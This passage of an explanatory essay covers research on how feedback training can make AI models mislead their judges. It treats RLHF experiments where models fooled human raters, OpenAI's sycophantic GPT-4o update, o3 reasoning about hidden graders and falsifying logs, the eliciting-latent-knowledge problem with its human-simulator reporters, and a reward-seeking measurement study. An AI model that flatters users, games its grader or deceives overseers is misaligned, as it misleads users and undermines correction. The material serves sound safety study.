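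If developers knew what the rater believed on seeing each log, they could correct for those beliefs. Ordinary RLHF failed in four small tests with a simulated rater. With this correction, it found the best policy in three of them, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Even a perfect account of the rater's beliefs may not be enough, because when two outcomes produce the same log, the rater's choices reveal only an average of their values, and more feedback cannot separate them.

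### An experiment with human raters

These are toy examples. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known attempt to find the same effect with real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a short program to solve a stated problem.

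The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on human judgments of such arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Their raters usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward matched human verdicts about as well as two people's verdicts matched each other.

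They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes with the passage, the question and the argument. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Change in human approval | False positive rate before training | After training |
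|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, task-specific reward model** | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Reading, general reward model** | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programming** | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness in any of the three settings, but it made raters worse at rejecting wrong outputs. The share of wrong outputs they accepted, which is the false positive rate b in the earlier formulas, rose by 24.1 points in the first reading setting and by 18.3 points in programming.

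The raters put at least as much effort into judging the later outputs. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more varied tests. But the later arguments had fewer contradictions, and their invented evidence, including statistics, was more believable. The later programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. One later program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. An earlier, more readable attempt had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

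### What the models and the reward model could see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found problems in the code behind these results, which had seemed to show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They had planned to build on the results, and they describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training, the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. When they checked the shortened stories with OpenAI's GPT-4o, it classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story.

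Neither side of the training process could therefore check whether most answers were right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. It had nothing to gain from reading the story, because most of the text was missing, but it could still earn more reward by sounding convincing.

They then repaired the reading task for the general reward model by giving both models the full story and telling the language model to reason before answering. This required a newer language model that could handle longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%. With the new model but the old, shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, so the full story accounts for most of the gain. Even with the shortened stories, though, accuracy no longer fell as the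 reward rose, so the original decline seems to have depended on the older model or the prompt as well as on the missing text.

One of the original researchers replied that human judges in earlier work had not read the whole story either. Many raters are in a similar position, since they often lack the time or knowledge to check an answer. But the earlier judges had other help in assessing an argument, and the paper doesn't mention that its reward models had no access to the story. A reader would naturally assume that the reward models could check answers against it.

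The human measurements still stand, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. People who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but the explanation for this has changed. A reward model that can't see the story is an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' partly informed rater, and the reading experiment shows the effect of training with such a judge. It gives little evidence about how often or how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect when the judge can check some of the facts.

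The programming result is only slightly better supported. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read. But the other descriptions were complete, and passing two simple tests is some evidence that a program works. With only ten raters, the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment.

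They also accept that, in theory, training on human approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products, but with feedback from users instead of annotators. An annotator is paid to compare answers, usually to someone else's question and according to written guidelines. A user gives a thumbs-up to an answer about their own plan, essay or argument with a friend, and may simply like being told they are right.

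### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

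Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could confirm their impression, and it decided to trust the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday it changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

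The trial with users couldn't easily have caught the problem because it relied on much the same judge as the training, like a forecasting test that reuses a faulty resolver. The expert testers were useful because they were a different judge, but there were few of them and they had only an impression to offer, which put them in a weak position to argue against good numbers.

The thumbs-up signal's contribution is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said only that the signal "likely" amplified the shift, and did not publish a version of the update trained without it. Still, the company knew what had changed in training, and its explanation matches what Shapira and colleagues' analysis would predict for users who prefer agreement.

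### Sycophancy in 2026

OpenAI responded in part by adding another reward signal, this one aimed specifically at sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how leading questions affect 106 language models, cites the GPT-5 documentation that describes this signal. Developers also increasingly train models with stronger AI judges, which may be less susceptible to sycophancy than users.

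Models are still sycophantic. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"; Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 models real requests for personal advice and compared their replies with people's. People took the user's side 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. (Lee points out that the highest-scoring model reached 94%, which fits a difference in percentage points but not the "49% more often" in some English-language reports.) The researchers also used about 2,000 Reddit stories in which most forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. A Reddit majority can also be wrong, but it is unlikely to have been wrong in half of these cases.

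The study's experiment with 2,405 people is more relevant to training. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. If these people had rated the model, they would have rewarded the flattery that harmed them.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the main chat products in September 2026. Another AI model counted the considerations for and against the participant's plan in each reply. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. This isn't necessarily an error, since some plans are good, but all the models also agreed with participants and flattered them on average. The researchers found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models, and their other measures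 showed no significant trend either, so a year and a half of attention to the problem doesn't seem to have made the typical model clearly less sycophantic.

### Do models think about the grader?

A model can become sycophantic without having learned that raters exist. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and that a trained model does not necessarily aim for reward itself. Training can therefore produce a simple habit, such as agreeing with users.

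A model trained on raters' rewards might learn a fixed habit, such as praising people, or it might learn what its grader likes and adapt its answers to satisfy that grader. Both kinds of model would behave the same way in training, but they should differ when circumstances change. If a user asks for the praise to stop, the model with the habit will keep praising them, while the model that adapts to its grader should stop as soon as it learns that this one dislikes praise.

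Evidence for the second possibility comes from models' chain of thought, the notes they write while working on a problem. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, during a stage of training that aimed only to make it more capable, before it had any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In tabletop games, the word means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does.

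Alignment tests check whether a model will lie, cheat or evade oversight. On these tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stage, although the training contained no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model wasn't saying this everywhere. Metagaming in the wider sense rose on both kinds of test. The model speculated about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its code, whether another language model would score how believable its answer was, and which keywords a scoring program might look for. Sometimes it searched its files for a grader.

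In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't metagaming more merely because it was writing more. The incentives also mattered. In one test, when the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would prevent its release, its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training. It did not increase when they said instead that a score below the threshold would prevent its release.

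Successful cheating remained very rare in the model's training tasks, even though the model thought about its grader. In many of the alignment tests, though, its rate of misbehaviour stayed about as high as before or increased. The model also made mistakes about what its graders would reward. It could recognise an alignment test and still conclude that the way to pass was to follow the user's instructions, when the test was designed to reward a refusal. In ordinary use, models rarely think about graders, or at least rarely write such thoughts down. The researchers confirmed such thoughts in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent inside the company, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

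Later alignment training had mixed effects. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of responses. On the test with the score threshold, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. In the log test, it dropped from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the log test stopped thinking about the grader or only stopped writing about it. Probes of a model's internal activity may eventually help distinguish the two.

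### The dispute over metagaming

None of this refutes Turner, because a model could learn to predict the judge without ever having reward as its goal. Its original training data includes text about reward models, graders and alignment tests, so it can reason about them before being rewarded for doing so. Graders are imperfect, so a model that predicts what a grader will reward will sometimes score higher than one that only does the task. Training then strengthens this reasoning, as it would any other behavior that raises the score. Psychologists see a similar effect when volunteers guess the purpose of an experiment and act accordingly.

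In the summer of 2026, a critic went further and attacked the concept of metagaming itself. The critic argued that whether a thought counts as metagaming depends on what lies inside the story of the task, which only the task's writer knows. One examiner may expect students to think about what would earn full marks, while another who writes almost the same question may not. A model has only the text, so to work out what the writer expects, it has to think about the writer, and that is already outside the story.

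The critic's main evidence was a transcript in which o3 had to say whether a piece of text was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour. The model's reasoning dealt at length with who had written the question and which dataset it came from, but the task seems to have required that kind of reasoning.

One of the two researchers replied that the concept of metagaming is loose and could be improved, but this transcript was not typical. They had included it to show how tangled a model's reasoning can become. In clearer cases, a model is given an ordinary task that doesn't mention monitoring and decides not to break a rule because a monitor might notice. The researcher also denied that the aim was to catch models being evil. The original post describes metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that is not harmful in itself.

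The critic is right about the borderline cases, which make any single percentage hard to interpret. The objection is weaker against a trend. If the tests and counting method stay the same and the count rises tenfold, as it did for awareness of alignment tests, something about the model has changed, even if people would disagree about which cases to count.

The critic and the researcher also disagree about how far this behaviour extends beyond tests. The critic uses the latest models every day, mostly to discuss software design, and almost never sees them cheat or look for a grader. Their everyday faults look more like reflexes. A model can explain accurately why its mannerisms irritate a particular user and then carry on with them, which makes little sense if it is trying to please that user or anyone judging on the user's behalf. The critic suspects that models pursue a grade mainly when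 a task looks as if it will be graded. The researcher replies that models also cheat fairly regularly in routine programming work.

Both sides could be describing the same models in different situations. A chat about software design has no obvious grader, whereas a long programming job with a set of tests to pass looks a lot like training. The two sides also agree more than their tone suggested. The critic accepts the results of an experiment in which researchers changed what models believed about their grader and the models' behaviour changed to match. A fixed habit would not explain that change.

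## Why might training produce a human simulator instead of an honest reporter?

An engineer who approves a faulty program could have found the fault with more time and better tests. But an AI system may also know things that its judges can't observe, however much effort they make. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used a story about a diamond in *Eliciting latent knowledge* to ask whether training could still produce honest answers about such things.

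### The diamond in the vault

The diamond sits in a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of this system is a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video.

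People can rate a video without understanding the actions behind it, so the system can use plans that no human would have thought of. But the video may look the same whether a plan keeps the diamond safe, lets a thief swap it for a glass copy, or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If fooling the camera is easier than stopping thieves, the search will tend to find plans that fool the camera.

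More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera, leaving people in an arms race with the machine that guards their diamond. The researchers would rather ask the predictor questions. If it correctly predicts that the video will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, its calculations must include the tampering somewhere. They don't formally define knowledge, but look for cases that leave little room for argument, in which the question is about something concrete, one answer is plainly wrong, and the predictor depends on the right answer to get the video right.

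The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

### Two reporters with the same score

Developers can train the reporter only on answers they can check, so they let a weak AI operate the vault with plans that people can follow. Sometimes the AI tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. The developers hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these cases will keep doing so when a stronger AI's plans are too subtle for people to follow.

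To work out what else it might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with probabilities that describe how they depend on one another. The two nets can have quite different variables. The person's net might have one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "abroad". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

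A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's variables. It finds the points that contain diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?"

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Part of the training data? |
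|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | No | No | Yes |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect copy | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters get identical scores in training. Adding the last case to the training data would make the problem worse, because people would label it "yes" and the direct translator would lose points. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that with flawless labels an AI might be as likely to report what the questioner believes as to report the truth.

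Training might favor either the honest reporter or the human simulator. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so looking up the answer may be easiest to learn, whereas a human simulator needs a model of human reasoning. But a predictor that is good at forecasting videos of people probably contains such a model already, and the reporter could reuse it.

Labels are also never perfect. If people repeatedly make the same mistake, a human simulator copies it and scores better on those questions than a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues think developers could cope with a few such errors if something else in training favoured honesty. For example, if a reporter loses 1 point for each answer marked wrong and the human simulator loses 5 points for some other reason, the two tie after five systematic errors and the direct translator scores worse after a sixth. Developers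 could reduce the number of errors by penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, using AI critics to point out how a confident judgment might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the reporter. Finding something that favours the direct translator in the first place is harder.

### Better labels

The 2021 report approaches this task as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation, even an unlikely one, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however a system reasons, because they fear that methods suited to today's systems could fail with little warning soon after AI overtakes people.

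The builder first proposes using cases where the observers are wrong but someone else knows the answer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what really happened. The camera's software might have a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, but the observers think to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, so they conclude that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observers gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

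But the operator is also human, so a reporter could match every label the operator gave by simulating a more thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would still fail if a stronger AI exploited something no human knows about, such as a transistor effect that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

AI assistants might teach people about such effects. Even if the assistants are honest, the breaker can object that this takes too much computation. The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, while people learn from arguments and experiments. Reaching the same knowledge the human way could take far more computation. Similarly, training a network to predict how a protein folds may take much less than training one that can explain why. Christiano and colleagues want a method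 that needs little more computation than training the original system. Within that limit, the assistants may leave some of the predictor's knowledge unexplained, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed person the developers could provide will fit all the labels.

The builder's last idea of this kind is to search directly for the changes to a person's Bayes net that most improve its predictions, and have people adopt the result. The breaker replies that the best net may have no variable for diamonds. It might describe only atoms, or quantities that have no human name. People who used it would predict the video very well but still be unable to label whether the diamond was there. This is called ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and categories someone uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues suspect that people would recognise the right correspondence between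 the net's description and their own if they saw it, but Christiano and colleagues couldn't describe a way to confirm it that would work for every net.

### Penalties on the human simulator

If better labels can't separate the two reporters, developers could look at how a reporter works and penalise features that only a human simulator should have. When two reporters answer the training questions equally well, training selects the one with the smaller penalty.

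A penalty on complexity may not rule out a human simulator, even though the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning and a direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. The size of that model is fixed, while the translator's dictionary grows with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules. They imagine people who see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and who talk about moving objects without knowing which patterns of cells make them up. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern for each object, so doubling the number of cells in every pattern doubles what it has to store. The rules people use for how the objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator is the simpler program if the objects are large enough.

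Penalising computing time has a better chance of working. A human simulator must run through a person's reasoning to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. The breaker replies that the reasoning may be easy in the training cases, so that simulating a person takes a small, fixed amount of computation, while translating from a predictor with trillions of variables takes more. Christiano and colleagues found this the most promising proposal they had considered by then, because developers might be able to choose training questions hard enough to make simulation slow.

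Another penalty relies on the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor normally has to determine where the diamond is before it can determine what the camera will show, so developers could penalise a reporter for waiting until late in the calculation to answer. This fails if a careful thief disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the thief will take it, so the reporter can answer soonest by reporting what people will believe.

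A human simulator works with any predictor that produces videos, while a direct translator works only with the predictor whose internal representations it learned to translate. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator can avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and answering with nonsense if it isn't. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description. A predictor that applies a few physical laws to a huge number of atoms might have one.

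Finally, people could compare answers across cases. If two plans are almost identical and a reporter mentions tampering only in the one where it is easy to see, the reporter is probably simulating a person. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to pass whatever comparisons people can make. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this reply "very far from watertight", since keeping false stories consistent across many cases might take more work than telling the truth.

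### The prize competition

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. According to its *ELK prize results*, most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered.

One group of entrants noticed that if the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in another but the video is the same, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different answers. Developers could therefore reward answers that are hard to predict from the video, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

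A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a number from which a computer generates random-looking results. Suppose a video would leave people 70% sure that the diamond is real. The reporter turns the internal state into a random-looking number between 0 and 1, answers "real" if the number is below 0.7, and otherwise answers "fake". The answer depends on the internal state and is hard to predict from the video, but it reveals nothing about the diamond beyond what the video shows, because the reporter never identifies which part of the state describes the diamond.

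Other entrants proposed penalising a reporter whose internal workings would help another model guess what people believe. A human simulator should help a lot, since it contains a model of human reasoning. The counterexample is a human simulator scrambled so that its workings don't help the other model. Cryptographers think it is probably possible to scramble a program so that it still works but its code is of no use for anything else. Much weaker scrambling would be enough here, and a scrambled human simulator could still be simpler and faster than a direct translator.

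The proposals that won full prizes were harder to defeat. Several would reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Random answers would not help much, but a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words or, if developers prevent that, in answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center accepted that this counterexample relies on a more pessimistic assumption than its earlier ones, because such a code might be too hard to compute.

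Another winning idea was to start with a predictor so simple that direct translation is easy, then improve the predictor and the reporter together in small steps. Many researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because that requires only small adjustments. But the predictor might develop a completely new way of representing part of the world. The reporter would then have to learn to translate that part all at once, and simulating a person may be simpler. The reporter could end up honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor happens to represent them.

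These counterexamples describe what could happen, so they are good evidence that nobody had found a guaranteed method but weak evidence about what ordinary training usually produces. Some involve systems very unlike real AI, such as a predictor that simulates every atom. Christiano and colleagues were fairly optimistic in 2021, and Christiano put the chance that a method could work even in the worst case at about 50%.

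### What the impossibility theorems prove

Five years later, Friedl and colleagues replaced the game with proofs. They illustrate their argument with an AI agent that reviews code. A human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and developers reward the agent for giving the same verdict. Later the agent reviews code with subtle faults that the engineer would miss.

Suppose the training data has 1,000 pieces of code, all simple enough for the engineer to label correctly. An agent that gives its own best judgment can match every label, and so can one that predicts the engineer's verdict. Of the next 100 pieces, 30 contain faults that both agents can detect but the engineer can't. Both agents had perfect training scores, but the first reports the 30 faults and the second approves the code, as the engineer would.

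The outcome is worse if the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training. If the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of fault, and 20 of the 1,000 pieces contain it, an agent that reports those faults scores 980, while one that has learned to overlook them scores 1,000. If the 20 mistakes were random, neither agent could predict them, and both would score about 980.

The theorems generalise this example, and depend on a few definitions:

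- An answer is **truthful** if it is true. It is **honest** if it is the answer the agent considers most probable, given its beliefs and what it observes. The football referee who follows mistaken linesmen is honest but not truthful.
- An agent is **robustly capable** if it does as well as possible by the standard of its reward, even when circumstances change. A weather-reporting agent whose wind gauge jams at zero should stop relying on the gauge and infer the wind from its other instruments.
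- An **evaluation simulator** gives the answer that the judge would consider correct. It is the same thing as a human simulator, except that the judge can also be a program.

Friedl and colleagues first prove that if an agent is capable enough and observes enough to determine the right answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers who can't see such an agent's beliefs can therefore reward honesty by rewarding truth, but only where they know the truth. The two main theorems cover what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong.

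**Theorem 5.1.** If the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, and is therefore dishonest.

A judge makes learnable mistakes, in this sense, if in some training case the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. With J for the judge's answer and Y for the true one, this means that

the y with the highest P(J = y | what the agent observes) ≠ the y with the highest P(Y = y | what the agent observes).

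The agent earns its reward by matching J, so its best policy is to give the value of J it considers most likely, even when it thinks another answer is more likely to be true.

This definition also covers some random mistakes. The first section's judge, who approves 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, makes mistakes that follow no pattern. But the judge will probably approve a claim that is only 45% likely to be true, so Theorem 5.1 applies. The theorem would not apply if the judge made random errors equally often on true and false claims, and less than half the time, because the judge's more likely verdict would then always match the answer that is more likely to be true.

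**Theorem 5.2.** Suppose the judge makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training cases, it may produce an evaluation simulator.

The proof compares the goal of giving the answer best supported by the evidence with the goal of matching the judge. As long as the judge is right, the same answers achieve both goals, so an agent that aims to match the judge does perfectly in training. When the judge starts to err, that agent gives the judge's wrong answer. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its developers meant to reward.

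### How far the theorems reach

The paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, suggests more than Theorem 5.2 proves. The theorem shows that we can't be certain of avoiding an evaluation simulator, but it doesn't give the probability of getting one, which could be 99% or one in a million.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. A training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. If it could produce any agent that does perfectly in training, then it could obviously produce an evaluation simulator that does perfectly in training. The theorem shows precisely that the evaluation simulator does perfectly in training, however accurate the training labels are.

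Christiano and colleagues' penalties are attempts to make training favor the honest reporter over the human simulator, and Theorem 5.2 doesn't show that all such attempts must fail. Even without penalties, gradient descent finds some solutions much more easily than others. But it isn't obvious which of the two it finds more easily, and developers who don't know can't treat a perfect training record as proof of honesty.

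Theorem 5.1 assumes that agents earn as much reward as possible, though it doesn't assume indifference. Real agents earn less. If the engineer's predictable mistakes affect 20 labels in a million, an agent gains very little reward by predicting them, and may never learn to do so during training.

To earn every available reward, the code reviewer only has to agree with the engineer on the training data. It could do this by predicting the engineer everywhere, or by judging code honestly except for the one kind of fault that the engineer overlooks. Both agents are dishonest by the paper's definition, which allows no exceptions, but the second would be far more useful on new code. The theorem shows that honesty can't be perfect if the judge's errors are learnable, but it doesn't show that one learnable error turns an otherwise honest agent into a complete simulator.

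Both theorems also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out ontology mismatch. Yet *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its 2021 report, called the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. Dropping the assumption would probably make the outlook worse. An honest agent would then have to translate its beliefs into the developers' terms, and in many of the counterexamples the human simulator has an advantage because this translation is complicated. Friedl and colleagues add that it might not even be clear what honesty means for an agent whose model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to the question.

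### Paying for an answer and shaping an answerer

Economists have long used mechanism design to get honest answers from people who would rather not give them. They set the rules of an auction or a vote so that each participant does best by revealing what they privately know. This raises the question of why the same methods wouldn't work on a reporter.

The standard example is the Vickrey auction. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a painting at $100. If the best rival bid is $80, an honest bid wins the painting for $80, and so does a bid of $90. A bid of $70 would lose the painting, even though the bidder could have had it for $20 less than its value to them. If the best rival bid is $110, the bidder could win only by overbidding, and would pay $10 too much. No other bid can do better than $100, so the bidder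 has no reason to bid anything else, and the auctioneer learns what the painting is worth to them.

A Vickrey auction gets honest bids because the bidder already wants the painting and the money, and the auctioneer hands over the painting to the winner. Friedl and colleagues point out that a reporter differs in both respects, because its aims come from training, which may reward several aims equally, and it has to stay honest even when no reward follows. The auction reveals what a bidder thinks of one painting, but it doesn't make the bidder give an honest valuation whenever a stranger asks.

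Developers could try to keep rewarding correct answers by checking a random sample. This could work for questions that someone can eventually check, as a prediction market does when its resolver is reliable. But it can't work for the stolen diamond, because the person giving the reward sees the same video as everyone else and would reward the wrong answer.

The scoring rules described in the first section have the same problem, since they too need an outcome to score against. They also score stated probabilities, whereas the reporter here gives a plain answer, such as "the diamond is gone".

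### Fitting the labels under the wrong interpretation

Even if developers found a way to exclude every human simulator, the remaining reporters could still be wrong, according to an objection from mathematical logic. A reporter that translates needs a dictionary linking human words to parts of the predictor. The training labels show whether its sentences match what people expect, but not whether the dictionary links each word to the right part.

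For example, a reporter might decide whether the diamond is on the pedestal by reading the part of the predictor that tracks the weight on the pedestal. In every training case, the weight is normal if the diamond is there and too low if it isn't, so this reporter gets a perfect score. It doesn't model human reasoning, and it reports a fact that the predictor uses. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy of the same weight, the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

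Logic gives a general reason to expect such cases. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard language of mathematical logic, is true under some interpretation. So it is not hard for a dictionary to make all the training answers true. In the extreme case, a reporter could work out which answer people expect and then construct an interpretation of the predictor that makes it true.

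More varied training data would help against the simpler mistakes. If some training cases include glass copies of the right weight, and people know which cases do, the weight-based dictionary fails. But people can include only the differences they have thought of and can label. They also can't count on being corrected, as a human translator can be by a speaker of the other language, because the predictor doesn't comment on how it is translated.

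Friedl and colleagues' proof allows for this kind of failure too. Its central step applies to any two goals that produce the same behaviour in training, and matching the judge is only one alternative to honesty. One proposed response is to train the reporter on experts' interpretations of the predictor's internal workings, instead of on answers about the vault. The reporter would then copy any systematic mistakes the experts made, but its training would at least reward it for describing what is in the predictor.

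## Can behaviour show which one is being predicted?

An honest reporter and a human simulator can have identical training records, so asking more questions of the same kind won't distinguish them. A better test is to keep the truth the same and change the judge, or what the predictor believes about the judge. If the answer changes, it depended on the judge.

By the formula from the first section, m = ap + b(1 − p), a forecast of the verdict can change when the judge changes, even if the forecaster's belief about the claim stays the same. Suppose two forecasters both give a claim a 30% chance of being true, but one predicts the verdict and the other predicts the truth. Under a lenient judge with a = 0.95 and b = 0.20, the forecaster predicting the verdict reports 0.425. Under a stricter judge with a = 0.70 and b = 0.05, that forecaster reports 0.245. The forecaster predicting the truth reports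 0.30 both times.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The cleanest experiment of this kind on language models is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what their grader rewards and compared how the copies behaved.

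They didn't put these beliefs in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe them or might recognise that it was being tested. In one of their transcripts, a model had to choose between what users preferred and what a grader preferred. It chose what users preferred, but only because it thought graders would reward that. Anyone who saw only the choice would have thought the model was loyal to users.

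Instead, the researchers trained the model further on documents that another AI had written, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. About 4,600 documents supported each belief, for example that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks. The documents described only what people or programs prefer, never how AI models respond, so the model couldn't just copy behaviour it had read about.

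Early trials with one belief at a time failed. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. A model that learns what its grader likes could similarly infer that users like the same things, and write that way for the users' sake.

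The researchers therefore always set the grader against an opposing authority. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers a feature f and the authority D prefers the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. If R is the share of answers that contain f, then

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

The gap is positive if the model's answers follow the grader, negative if they follow the other authority, and zero if neither affects them.

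The study usually reports the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate R with ln(R/(1 − R)) before subtracting. A plain difference understates changes near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% is a change of only one point, while going from 50% to 67% is a change of 17, but both roughly double the odds.

### How the gap grew during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from the run that trained o3 only for capability. They used three Python style choices: whether to build lists in one line or with a loop, which quotation marks to use, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. None has a correct answer, so a model has little reason of its own to prefer one side. The opposing authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it.

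Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority opposed it. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems but small or uncertain on some other tests.

Later checkpoints might be better at absorbing documents. The comparison between the other authorities doesn't fully rule this out, since a model with no preference between users and leadership would have no gap however well it absorbed the documents. The researchers separately examined this explanation and the possibility that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to remember the documents, and concluded that neither accounts for the rise.

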